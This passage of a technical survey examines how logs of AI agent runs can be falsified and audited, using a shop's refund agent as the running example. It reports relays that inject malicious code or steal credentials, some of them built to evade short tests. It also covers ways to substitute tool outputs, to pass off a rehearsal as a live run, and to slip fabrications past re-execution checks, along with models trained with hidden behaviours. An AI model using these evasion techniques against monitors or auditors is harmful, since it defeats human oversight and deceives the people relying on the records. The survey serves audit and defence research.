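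In the refund run, too, whoever handles the plain text can change it, and the result can pass every later check. The shop doesn't need a relay to do this because it runs the harness. But a relay can make an honest shop's log wrong. If the harness sends the model a limit of $500 and the relay changes it to $5,000, the log will show $500 and the agent will appear to have ignored the limit. A dishonest shop could also blame a relay for a substitution it made itself.

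### How often relays interfere

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 relays, which they call routers. They bought access to 28 through online marketplaces and found 400 free ones in public communities. Nine relays, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into replies; one of these was paid and eight were free. Seventeen relays used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had sent through it.

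Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes two relays designed to avoid detection. One began making changes only after 50 requests, and the other made them only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking its user, so a short test would have missed both.

An honestly run relay can also become dangerous if attackers break into it or if it forwards traffic to a malicious relay. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy relays. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval.

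*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The researchers confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 replies. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off, but none did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later.

Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The relays may have added text to the requests or reported false numbers. If they added text, the model received input that doesn't appear in any log on the customer's side.

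The two measurements are compatible, but neither gives a rate for relays in general. Wu and colleagues sent harmless, separate requests, which might not trigger an attack that activates only when credentials appear or a session runs long. They warn against pooling their rates with those of earlier studies. They also chose relays that accept credit cards or PayPal and have an English interface, so their sample leaves out much of the market that Liu and colleagues examined.

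### Signatures from the model provider

If the provider signs what its model produced, a relay can't change it undetected. The May 2026 study proposes a scheme called sign-c, which works as follows:

1. A small program next to the agent signs the request.
2. A gateway in front of the model checks this signature and passes the request on.
3. When the model replies, the gateway picks out the parts that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls, in order, with their names, identifiers and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.
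4. The gateway signs these parts together with a hash of the request.
5. The program next to the agent recomputes the signed data from what arrived. If they differ, or if there is no signature, it rejects the reply before the agent acts.

In symbols, the gateway signs

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

where s is the session, t the turn within it, q the request and c the executable part of the reply. The function κ puts data into a standard form, because relays often reorder fields or change spacing. The program next to the agent knows in advance that this provider signs its replies, so a relay can't get around the check by removing the signature.

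In the tests, the program rejected every altered reply and accepted all 694 unaltered ones. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 0.4%. The whole procedure added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to a model call that took 17.8 seconds. The tests did not cover replies that arrive in pieces or that a relay translates from one provider's format into another's, and either could cause false alarms.

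The program next to the agent doesn't help against a dishonest shop, because the shop controls the program and its key. A provider's signature over the full request can still help an auditor in the first variant, where the model received $500, because the signed request would contradict a log that records $5,000. This would require extending the standard form in sign-c, which keeps tool calls but not tool outputs. In the second variant, the request itself contained $5,000, so the provider's signature would match the false log.

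*AEX* (2026) proposes a signed statement from the provider that links the complete reply to the request. Each intermediary that changes a request or a reply adds a receipt for its change. An auditor could then tell whether the model received what the harness had sent. If the shop blamed a relay for changing the limit, the auditor could determine who changed it, provided the auditor trusts the parties that sign. The statement and receipts wouldn't show whether the harness had copied the database's result correctly.

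Some providers already sign parts of their models' output so that they can recognise it when the harness sends it back, but outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where the output came from. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning and that Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. Ansari found no such signatures on tool calls from OpenAI or Amazon's Bedrock service.

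Provider signatures are also reliable only if the provider is independent of the operator. If the shop runs an openly available model on its own machines, it is its own provider and can sign any request and reply it likes.

### Receipts from the service that answered

To expose the second variant, a verifier needs evidence of what the database returned before the harness touched it. *Notarized Agents* has the service that answers a call sign a receipt for it. Suppose for the moment that an outside company runs the shop's order database. The protocol, called Sello, would then work like this:

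1. The agent's request carries an access token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The database company answers the request and writes a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer, the time, and whether the call succeeded.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own private key and publishes it in a public append-only log.
4. The owner later finds the receipt by a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

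The receipt contains the hash of an answer with a $500 limit. An auditor who hashes the answer in entry 3, which has a $5,000 limit, gets a different value. This check reveals the substitution in both variants, because in both the log differs from what the database sent.

In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. These figures leave out the time to send the receipt to a public log, which the service can do after answering the agent. A signed receipt takes up 467 bytes however long the answer is. An owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds of processor time.

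Sello protects an owner from a separate company that hosts the agent. In the refund run, the shop is both owner and operator, so the receipts are encrypted for the party under suspicion. For the auditor to read them, the shop would have to hand over its decryption key or put the auditor's key into the token from the start. Even without a key, an auditor who has the token can find its receipts and see which service signed each one. If the shop discloses fewer receipts than the auditor finds, it is withholding some. But the shop could have used a second token that the auditor doesn't know about.

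The public log is another weak point. An auditor can prove that a particular receipt is in the log, but a search for all receipts with a given token may miss some because the index is incomplete or the log's operator leaves them out. Publishing each receipt in several independent logs makes it less likely that a search will miss one. An auditor can also download a whole log and search it.

If the database company colludes with the shop, it can sign a receipt for $5,000. *Notarized Agents* suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real action often involves more than one. This would help with the payment, which a bank also records, but less with the refund limit, which may be stored only in the database.

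The paper puts adoption of receipts in 2026 at zero because services have no reason to issue them. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* likewise argues that users, relays and providers will adopt a defense against relays only if it benefits them, and proposes introducing protections in stages, each with an immediate benefit.

### Notarised web sessions and trusted hardware

A notary can provide similar evidence without the service's cooperation. A saved copy of an ordinary encrypted web session doesn't convince a third party, because the client and the server share the keys that protect it. The shop could have written the server's half itself. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, address this with a method that divides the client's role between two parties:

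1. The harness and the notary open an encrypted connection to the service together. Neither can complete it without the other.
2. The harness alone can read what passes. The service sees an ordinary connection.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the session, which fixes its content without revealing it.
4. The harness shows the auditor the relevant parts, such as the refund limit, and keeps passwords and customer data hidden.
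5. The auditor checks these parts against the notary's signature and the identity of the server.

Grigor and colleagues' system, VET, collects a proof for each call to a model or tool and checks that the proofs are consistent with each other. In the first variant, both proofs would contain $500, which contradicts the log. In the second, one proof would contain the database's answer of $500, and the next would contain a request to the model with $5,000. The shop can't produce a set of proofs that supports its false limit, as long as the notary and the services are honest.

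A faster alternative sends the traffic through a proxy in trusted hardware (a trusted execution environment), which certifies what passed through it. But the proxy reads everything in plain text, so a flaw in the hardware could expose the customer's data and the shop's keys. Grigor and colleagues measured both methods. The table gives the average time per message in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | Trusted-hardware proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
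|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

Notarised messages take longer as a run goes on because the harness resends the whole conversation with every request. The refund run has only a few model calls, so each message would take about as long as the first. Messages late in a long coding session would take far longer, unless the harness periodically shortened the conversation.

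The researchers also built a trading agent that combines the two methods. It fetches public market prices through the hardware proxy and uses notarised sessions for the model's decisions, because the requests to the model contain secrets. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a notarised session and 4.2 seconds with the proxy, a difference that hardly matters for an agent that trades only occasionally.

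A notary that colludes with the shop, or whose signing key the shop has stolen, can certify a session that never took place. Several notaries could share the role, so the shop would have to corrupt more than one. Running the notary in trusted hardware also helps, but it made sessions of 32 messages about 12% slower. VET assumes that the services answer honestly and don't collude with the operator. It also can't force the operator to hand over a proof, so the shop could claim it had lost the proof for the database call.

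Trusted hardware can also protect the relay. Xie and colleagues ran the part of a relay that handles plain text in such hardware, and the client checks which program is running there before sending anything. The design blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2.0 of which came from the hardware. It was not meant to stop physical attacks on the hardware or attempts to infer its secrets from side effects such as timing. The protection begins only when the harness sends the request, so a shop that swaps the limit in its own harness can still send the false figure through a relay that alters nothing.

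In principle, the model could run in trusted hardware too, and the provider could certify which model had produced a reply. Ansari found that none of the four large providers he examined offered this through its ordinary service, although some rent out suitable hardware. A notarised session proves that the provider's server sent the reply, but the auditor still has to trust the provider about which model wrote it.

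### Tools that the operator owns

In the refund run described at the start, the shop owns the order database, so a receipt from the database would carry the shop's signature. A notarised session would prove that the shop's server had returned $5,000, but the shop could have programmed the server to return that amount.

The shop could also raise the limit in the database to $5,000, run the refund and then set the limit back to $500. During the refund, the database correctly returns $5,000, the model reads that figure and the log records it. Comparing these records will not reveal the change, and trusted hardware would certify only that the genuine database program had looked up the figure. The auditor would need an anchored history of the refund limits, or a copy of the terms that the customer received with the order. The payment company's record of the original purchase would help only if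 the refund exceeded the purchase price.

When a command runs on the operator's own machine, often no outside party observes the result. Suppose a coding agent runs a set of tests and three fail, but the log records that all passed. No other company answered the command, so none can issue a receipt, and there was no web session to notarise. If the model runs at an outside provider, the provider's copy of the next request shows the test result the model received. Comparing that copy with the log would reveal a change the recorder made afterwards, but not a false result that the harness gave the model.

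For local tools, Grigor and colleagues suggest running the tool in trusted hardware, which they estimate would take up to 1.3 times as long. Mathematical proofs that a program ran correctly would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they take roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long as the program. Either method could show that a particular test program produced a given result from a given set of files. The auditor would still have to check that these were the right files, since an operator could run the tests on an older version of the code that passes them.

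## Presenting another run's record as this one

The shop can also leave the log of the live refund unaltered and hand over the log of a different run. Suppose it keeps a test copy of its system, with the same agent, a copy of the order database and a dummy payment tool that moves no money. It gives the test copy the customer's request, and this time the agent waits for approval. The first four entries and the last match those in the live refund's log, but entry 5 is the human approval, and entry 6 is the dummy tool's report that it paid $4,800.

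In process replay, the shop files this log as the log of the live refund. Nobody has changed an entry, every hash and signature is valid, and the log matches the anchor that the shop deposited after the rehearsal. Only the claim about which refund it describes is false. Process replay misleads the auditor about a single event, rather than about how often the agent succeeds, as picking the best of many test runs does.

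Whether the payment company can expose the swap depends on how much detail the log contains. If entry 6 gives only the order number and the amount, it matches the company's records. If it also gives a time and a transaction number, then to match the records the shop would have to rehearse after the real payment, set back the test copy's clock and make the dummy tool return the real transaction number. The log would then put the approval before the payment at 14:02:10, but its anchor would be dated later than the payment. An auditor who expects a trusted timestamp from before every large payment would find none. A notarised response from the payment company would also expose the dummy tool.

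### What ties a log to one occasion

To tie a log to one run, the verifier needs something in it that no other run could contain. One option is a nonce, a random number that the verifier chooses and the operator can't predict. IETF's *RFC 9334*, a document from the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes how a computer can prove its state to a remote verifier. It covers three ways to establish that the evidence is fresh:

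- A timestamp works if the two sides' clocks roughly agree.
- A nonce needs no common clock, but it takes an extra message, and the verifier has to remember the number.
- An epoch ID is a value that a distributor broadcasts to everyone at intervals. If an attacker delays the broadcast, a verifier may accept evidence from an earlier period as fresh.

Suppose an auditor sends the shop a nonce at 14:00 and receives a signed log containing it at 14:05. The shop must have signed the log within those five minutes. But the entries inside may be older, because the shop could have copied them from an earlier run, added the nonce and recomputed the hashes. The document proposes that the sender state how old each value was when it produced the evidence. If the shop truthfully states that the approval was ten minutes old, the approval was at most 15 minutes old when the auditor received the log. However,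 a dishonest shop can state any age.

The shop can also hold its rehearsal after the nonce arrives. To prevent this, the payment company could require every payment request to include the hash of the log so far, including the nonce. The log of a rehearsal held after the payment would not match that hash. The shop could still rehearse first and send the rehearsal's hash with the real payment. But a human would then have approved before the money moved, though perhaps thinking it was only a test.

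Sequence numbers help reveal a missing run. If the live refund is run 1041 and the rehearsal is run 1042, an auditor who receives the log of run 1042 can ask for the log of run 1041. But a test copy with its own counter can also produce a run 1041, so the number has to come from a counter that the shop can't reset or duplicate, such as one that the auditor keeps.

The party that orders the run can also sign the order. For example, the customer signs a request containing the order number, the amount and a nonce, and the recorder stores it in entry 1. The shop can't forge a signed request for a refund nobody ordered, but it can put a real one into the test copy, where the signature is as valid as in the live run. The auditor therefore has to accept only one log for each signed order and know that it is the right one.

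### Tool results from the wrong run

Runs can also get mixed up by accident. *TRAP* cites a bug report in which one conversation's saved state leaked into another's in the agent framework LangGraph.js. It also cites a vulnerability in a widely used toolkit for connecting models to tools that could send one client's response to another. In such cases, an honest recorder would log a genuine result under the wrong run.

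The researchers tested how agents respond to a record from another run. In one example, an agent that should cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 from another task and cancels order 1837 instead. They tried eight models in three agent frameworks on seven kinds of task, usually with ten trials for each combination. On average, 64.9% of trials ended with a wrong change, such as the cancellation of an order that should have stayed open. The error rate depended far more on the model than on the framework. Claude Opus 5 made a wrong change in 1.9% of trials and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 96.7%.

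A result can have the right order number and still be invalid. In a file-sharing task, Qwen3.8-Max never acted on a result about the wrong file, but it made an error whenever the result was about the right file and was out of date, had already been used, or arrived in the wrong order. An auditor makes the same kind of error by accepting the rehearsal because it has the right customer, order and amount.

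The researchers then added three defenses to the program between the agent and its tools:

- Call-ID binding rejects a result unless it carries the identifier of the call that is waiting for an answer.
- One-shot tickets let the agent use each result for only one action.
- World-state epochs give each result the version number of the data it describes, and block actions based on an old version.

Each defense eliminated the errors in tests with GPT-5.5 on two kinds of task, without blocking legitimate actions. A simpler check that compared only the object's identifier failed against repeated results. These defenses protect an honest shop from its own software, but they can't constrain a dishonest shop, because the shop runs the program that enforces them.

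### One commitment per execution

Alimoglu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, applies the same idea to whole records. The protocol is for AI workflows whose stages run on computers with different owners. Each stage of a run gets an execution identifier:

eid = H(w || i || H(x))

Here w identifies the workflow, i is the stage number and x is the stage's input. The recorder stores hashes of the stage's input, output and context on a blockchain under this identifier. A program on the blockchain accepts only one such commitment from each recorder for each identifier.

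On a public test network, the program rejected a second, conflicting commitment for the same execution, even though it had a higher sequence number. With sequence numbers alone, a recorder could submit new versions of the same run indefinitely. Once the shop has registered the live refund, it can't register the rehearsal under the same identifier.

But the shop supplies the description used to compute the identifier. If it gives the workflow a second name, w changes and so does the hash, and the blockchain program treats the same run as two unrelated ones. The shop could register the live refund under one name and the rehearsal under the other, then show the auditor whichever record it prefers. To close this gap, the dispatcher (the party that ordered the run) would have to sign the description. Alimoglu lists this signature among the parts still missing from the protocol.

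The shop could also register the rehearsal first and never register the live run. A recorder can, without leaving a trace, drop an unfavourable commitment before it reaches the blockchain. In another test, a recorder that was temporarily offline signed two continuations of one chain and disclosed only one. The published chain was consistent and contained no sign of the other continuation. Alimoglu suggests having witnesses countersign the latest hash and compare records, which would reveal a hidden branch if at least one witness is honest and reachable.

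### How far models repeat themselves

Some papers also use "replay" to mean running a step again to check a log rather than falsify it. How much a verifier can learn this way depends on how consistently the model answers. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents but does not guarantee that it will reproduce a hosted model's answers exactly. Providers change their models, so "re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment".

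A reproducibility study published in 2026 compared nine models from seven providers. The researchers repeated each prompt ten times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely continuation. They reported using 100 prompts, which would require 9,000 calls, but counted only 5,400, so their description of the experiment must be wrong or incomplete.

The main measure, CharMatch, is the number of positions at which two answers have the same character, divided by the length of the longer answer. Pairs of answers from the same model averaged 0.538, compared with 0.114 for pairs from different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent at 0.987, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. These are mostly older models, and the scores don't carry over to current ones.

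CharMatch is a crude measure. "Paid $4,800" and "Paid $4,300" agree in ten of eleven positions and score 0.91, although the amounts differ. If one answer is "It paid $4,800" and the other is "paid $4,800", the extra word shifts every character and the score is 0. The best single threshold for deciding whether two answers came from the same model was 0.146. Kimi K2.5's average score is barely above that threshold and its scores vary widely, so a verifier would often reject its genuine answers.

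The measure is better at detecting a different model over many prompts. The researchers trained hidden behaviours into three open models and compared the altered versions with the originals. They detected the change in about 99% of tests with ten prompts, because the training had also changed the models' ordinary answers.

Their Bounded Divergence Theorem limits how much a substituted model can differ from the declared one if it passes every check. Suppose the two would differ noticeably on a share p of all prompts. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all pass is (1 - p)^n. If all n do pass, the verifier can conclude with confidence 1 - α that the share is at most

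ε = 1 - α^(1/n)

With 50 prompts and 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ε is 1 - 0.01^(1/50), or about 8.8% (the study's table has 8.9%). With 200 prompts, ε falls to 2.3%. So if an auditor re-executes 50 random steps and all of them match, as many as 88 of every 1,000 steps in the log could still come out differently under the declared model.

The theorem applies only if the prompts are a random sample of real use and the shop can't treat the sampled ones differently. It also concerns a model's general behaviour, so it provides little evidence about any one log. If the shop falsified one refund log out of 1,000, an auditor who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of picking it. In a chain of agents, if nobody can re-execute one agent's work, the later agents' inputs are in doubt.

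### The median of several re-executions

A verifier can allow for a model's normal variation by running the step several times. Alimoglu's check works as follows:

1. The recorder commits to its output and to a policy, which fixes how to measure the distance between two outputs and the largest acceptable distance, τ. Nobody can pick a more lenient threshold afterwards.
2. A challenger runs the stage again k times with the recorded input.
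3. The challenger measures the distance from the recorded output to each of the k new ones.
4. If the median of these distances is at most τ, the recorded output passes.

The distance is measured between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and it is close to 0 for two texts on the same subject. With k = 5 and distances of 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.31 and 0.70, the median is 0.10. Using the median prevents one odd re-execution from determining the result.

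Alimoglu tried the check on a three-stage workflow that answers questions from HotpotQA, a collection of quiz questions that require facts from more than one text. With τ set to 0.608, it accepted 44 of 45 honest reproductions and rejected 104 of 105 divergent pairs. The divergent pairs were answers to different questions, which almost any measure can tell apart. Because they came from only 15 questions, each answer appears in many pairs, and Alimoglu does not treat one error in 105 as an error rate. The distances of honest and divergent pairs overlapped between 0.577 and 0.651, so no threshold could have sorted them all correctly.

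An earlier version of the paper reported perfect separation. Alimoglu traced this result to choosing the threshold on the same pairs used to score it, and to a prompt that the policy had not fixed.

The harder test used dishonest recorders. Some submitted an answer to an unrelated question, and others had a model write a confident but false answer to the actual question. The two more elaborate kinds of recorder first ran the stage themselves, then chose the false answer most likely to pass. The table gives the number of correct verdicts, meaning honest outputs accepted and all others rejected. Its last column uses a different threshold, explained below.

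| Recorded output | Fixed threshold, k = 1 | Fixed threshold, k = 5 | Threshold per execution, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Answer to another question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answer to the same question | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer aimed at the fixed threshold | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer aimed at the per-execution threshold | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

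At k = 5, the fixed threshold let through 27 of the 29 fabrications on the same input. One of them reversed the order and dates of two battles in the American Civil War, but its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115. Both texts were about the same battles, and the embedding measures little besides subject matter. In the refund run, "the agent paid after approval" and "the agent paid before approval" would probably be close together too.

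### Why more samples do not help

The false answers to the same question had a typical distance of 0.240 from the re-executions, far below the threshold of 0.608. Running the stage more often brings the estimate of that distance closer to 0.240, so the fabrication passes with greater certainty. More samples would help against a fabrication whose true median distance is above the threshold, because one unusually close re-execution would no longer be enough for it to pass, but the study included no attacks of that kind.

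The fixed threshold is so loose because it has to suit the most variable stage that the protocol will ever judge. Honest outputs in this workflow were typically only 0.088 apart, a seventh of what the threshold allowed. Alimoglu therefore tested a threshold computed separately for each execution. The challenger measures how far the k re-executions are from one another and accepts the recorded output if

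median distance ≤ μ + κσ

where μ is the mean of those distances, σ their standard deviation and κ = 1. Five re-executions give ten such distances. If they average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.14. An output at 0.240 then fails, though the reversed battles at 0.115 would pass, as they also did in the actual test.

This rule detected 19 of the 29 fabrications and rejected none of the honest outputs. Part of the gain comes from being stricter. To measure that part, Alimoglu looked for the strictest fixed threshold that would also have accepted all 15 honest outputs. That threshold, 0.437, detected 9 of the 29. A real verifier couldn't have chosen it in advance, because finding it required knowing the outcomes.

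An attacker who knows the rule can try to choose an answer that passes it, but must commit to that answer before the challenger runs its re-executions, so it can only estimate the threshold from its own runs. In the test, the rule caught 11 of 15 such attempts. Most of these would have failed even if the attacker had known the exact threshold, because the rule was too strict for them. The rule would have caught 6 of 10 attempts by an attacker free to skip the most predictable questions.

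The rule also needs enough re-executions. With k = 3, the spread is estimated from only three distances, and the rule wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest outputs. With k = 4, it wrongly rejected 2. With k = 5, it accepted all 15, but that is weak evidence. With 15 trials, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate of honest outputs runs from 80% to 100%, so the rule might still accuse one honest recorder in five. The interval for detecting fabrications runs from 47% to 80%. All the figures come from a single artificial workflow, and no recorder in the study had committed to the per-execution rule.

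Even a perfect version of this check would not detect process replay, because the rehearsal's outputs are genuine answers from the declared model to the right input, which is what the check accepts. An auditor might notice that the rehearsal is unusual, but that would not distinguish it from the honest log of a run in which the agent happened to wait for approval. If the agent waits only 20% of the time, there is a 94% chance that it pays before approval in at least three of five re-executions, whichever of the two logs the auditor is checking.

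### Reconstructing a run from recorded outputs

Many systems replay a run without calling the model again, because its answers could change. They run the surrounding program and supply each model reply and tool output from the log. For the refund, the program would start with the customer's request, read the recorded $500 when it reached the database call, and read the recorded confirmation when it reached the payment, without sending any money.

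Rhodes and Kang prove that such a reconstruction ends in the same result and the same changes to stored data as the original run. Their record includes a replay context, which contains the versions of the planner and the rules, the random seeds and every outside input the run received. Each entry carries a hash of the parts of this context that it depends on, so nobody can swap in a different input unnoticed. The proof goes through the entries in order. If the state before an entry and the inputs match the original run, a deterministic program produces the same next state.

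This works only if the program is deterministic and the record lists every input. If the shop's policy check also reads a holiday discount that nobody recorded, all the hashes are correct but the reconstruction may give a different answer. Rhodes and Kang show that a verifier can't discover such an input from the log alone, so they treat it as a risk the operator has to control. They also estimate that an agent that reads long documents may need 10 to 100 times as much storage for its inputs as for the events.

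agrepl, which Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents as a tool for developers, does this without changes to the agent. A proxy between the agent and the network records every outside request and response. For the reconstruction, agrepl cuts off the network and answers each request from the recording. In 250 reconstructions of five kinds of task, the result always matched the original. The median step took 98.3% less time, since no model or service had to produce an answer.

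*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar system that finds each recorded reply by a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, the model's name and the available tools. If a developer changes one word of the instructions, the hash no longer matches any recorded reply, which helps show where a new version of an agent departs from the old one. The paper calls a successful reconstruction in strict mode "a proof that the run is reproducible". This is proof only in a narrow sense, because the recorded replies come from the log under examination. If the shop had invented a model reply and stored it under the right hash, the reconstruction would use it and succeed.

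The operator doesn't have to invent any replies for the rehearsal, because its log already contains everything that the test copy received. A reconstruction from that log would reproduce the approval, the dummy payment and the final message perfectly. Rhodes and Kang say that such a match establishes internal consistency under the recorded context. The result is the same whether that context came from the live system or from a test copy, unless an outside party signed something in it that only the live system could have received.

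If the auditor also obtained the live log, whether they noticed a difference would depend on what they compared. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which two runs can agree: the final decision, the set of tools used, the order of the tool calls, and the calls with their arguments. The live refund and the rehearsal agree at every level. In both, the agent queries the database, runs the policy check, pays $4,800 and reports success. The human approval is not a tool call, so none of these comparisons would show that it came after the payment in one run and before it in the other.

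## Why agents and tool calls give more ways to falsify a record

Suppose a customer only asks the shop's chatbot what the refund limit is, and it answers $500. The record has two entries, and the customer has seen both. If the shop later changes the answer to $5,000, deletes the exchange or presents a different one, the customer will know, although a screenshot may not convince a court. The shop has no tool output to replace, and it can't reorder the entries because an answer must follow its question.

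In the refund run, the customer sees only the first and last of the seven entries. The shop has reason to falsify only the five in between.

### The path of one tool call

Take the $4,800 payment in entry 5. The amount passes through six points on its way into the log:

1. The model provider's server runs the model, which produces a tool call for $4,800.
2. A relay, if the shop uses one, decrypts the reply and forwards it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) stresses that the reply the provider produced and the reply the agent receives are then two separate things. The agent can't tell whether they match, as Xie and colleagues note.
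3. The harness reads the call and may run it through hooks, which are small programs that inspect calls. In the robot harness that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes, a hook can rewrite or block a call before it reaches the tool, and the model can't bypass it.
4. The tool server, the program that carries out the call, sends the request to the payment company and returns the answer.
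5. The recorder writes an entry from what the harness passes to it.
6. The log store keeps the entry. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple JSON file that a malicious tool can overwrite, while operating systems restrict who may write to their logs.

The harness also passes the payment company's answer back to the model, so the provider receives a copy, but only of the version the harness sends.

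The table lists what someone who controls each point could do to the log, either directly or by changing what the recorder receives.

| Point | Edit after the run | Delete | Reorder | Substitute tool output | Present another run's log | Who else holds a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | no | calls within a reply | calls within a reply | before the model reads it | no | relay, harness |
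| Relay | no | calls within a reply | calls within a reply | before the model reads it | no | model provider |
| Harness | no | by not passing on a step | by delaying a step | yes | by running a rehearsal | model provider, for model traffic |
| Tool server | no | by not reporting an action | by giving false times | yes | by replacing a real service with a dummy | payment company, for payments |
| Recorder | no | yes | yes | yes | by writing a false run number | model provider and payment company, in part |
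| Log store | yes | yes | yes | in stored entries | by filing the wrong log | nobody, unless the shop sends copies out |

Hash chains and anchors protect against changes in the log store. At the other five points, falsification happens before the recorder computes a hash or while it writes the entry. The shop runs the last four points itself. Outside copies come only from the model provider and the payment company, at the two ends of the path.

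### More parties handle each step

When more parties handle a record, it is harder to tell which one caused a mismatch. Suppose the provider's copy has a tool call for $4,800 and the log has one for $480. The relay, the harness, the recorder or the log store could have changed the amount.

A third copy narrows this down. If the payment company received a request for $4,800, the relay and the harness probably passed the amount on correctly, and the change happened in the recorder or the log store, which both belong to the shop. The database lookup has no such third copy, because the shop runs the database.

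### The agent's own software writes most of the record

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which links between steps get into a record. The harness records some directly, such as which tool the agent called and what the tool returned. A person or a model infers others afterwards, such as whether the $500 limit influenced the payment. Finding that out requires an experiment, such as repeating the step with a different limit. The agent declares the rest, for instance when it gives a reason for an action. Its stated reasoning also counts as a declaration, because the model wrote it and it is not an observation of how the model reached its decision.

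Current tracing captures the first kind best, but its coverage of that kind is still uneven. Of the 27 entries in the survey's comparison of systems and benchmarks, only TRAIL, AgentOps and AgentTrace cover every kind of source, from instructions and tool calls to memory and messages between agents. The survey also found no agreed measure of how complete a record is, since whatever is missing from a record leaves no trace in it. It suggests building a reference harness that records everything and scoring other recorders against it.

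Records can be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. In one run that Dai and colleagues describe, the model sent three. SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model to send a single call, and left both the reply and the rejection out of its record. It omitted replies from its records for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across all the harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records looked complete but would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

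Readers also overestimate how much independent support a record contains. Dai and colleagues had three AI models answer questions about runs and quote the passages they relied on. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. That material consisted of a failing test from before the run and the code changes at its end, so the models relied on the harness for everything in between. The models also overstated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

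According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity center of NIST, the American standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. The operator could still falsify such logs, because it would run the recorder.

### Concurrent and delegated work has no single order

Steps that run at the same time have only a partial order, so several logs can be equally correct. Delegation multiplies the possibilities. Suppose the refund agent starts two sub-agents, one to make the payment and one to check for fraud, and each writes three entries. If each sub-agent's entries stay in their own order, there are still

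6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to merge them into one log. The shop could choose one in which the fraud warning comes after the payment, even if the warning came first. Neither sub-agent's own log would need to change, unless it contained times that contradicted the merged order.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of keeping such records coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents. This makes technical sense because that operator sees all the agents. But here the operator is the shop, so the party under suspicion would decide how to merge the evidence.

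### Outside data change

An auditor can't check the log of a run that used tools just by repeating the run, because the data it used may have changed. If the log shows a refund limit of $5,000 but the same lookup returns $500 a month later, an honest shop may be unable to prove that it lowered the limit in between.

The tools also change. The scheme in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* identifies an open-source tool by a hash of its code, but a closed-source tool only by a hash of its public description (its name, version, and input and output formats). The supplier can therefore change what a closed-source tool does without changing its hash. A re-execution might then give a different result even though the log is accurate and the tool appears to be the same.

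### Summaries and short retention periods

Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long runs a harness may replace older messages with a summary. Suppose the summary of the database lookup reads "refund limit checked". If the recorder saves only the current context, the log will not contain the $500 figure. If it saves the original answer but not the summary, an auditor may wrongly assume that the figure was still in the model's context when it paid. To reconstruct the decision, the auditor needs the original answer, the summary, and a record of when the summary replaced the answer.

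Scheduled deletion also removes evidence. Suppose the model provider deletes its copies after 30 days and the customer disputes the refund after 45. By then, only the shop has a copy of the model's replies. Early deletion can be justified because a complete log can contain personal data and access credentials, which make it a target for thieves. Wang and colleagues note that keeping less data conflicts with making logs tamper-evident, because the deleted material may be just what a verifier would check. A shop with something to hide can also choose a short retention period in advance, and the resulting gap will look like one left by a shop concerned about privacy.

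### The Chain Verifiability Theorem

When one agent's output is the next agent's input, a single agent that nobody can check affects all the later ones. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* states this as a theorem about a chain that starts with a person or organization and continues through agents 1 to n. It makes these assumptions:

- An attacker may control agents, but not people or organizations.
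- Each agent's input comes from the party before it, and both sign a record containing a hash of that input.
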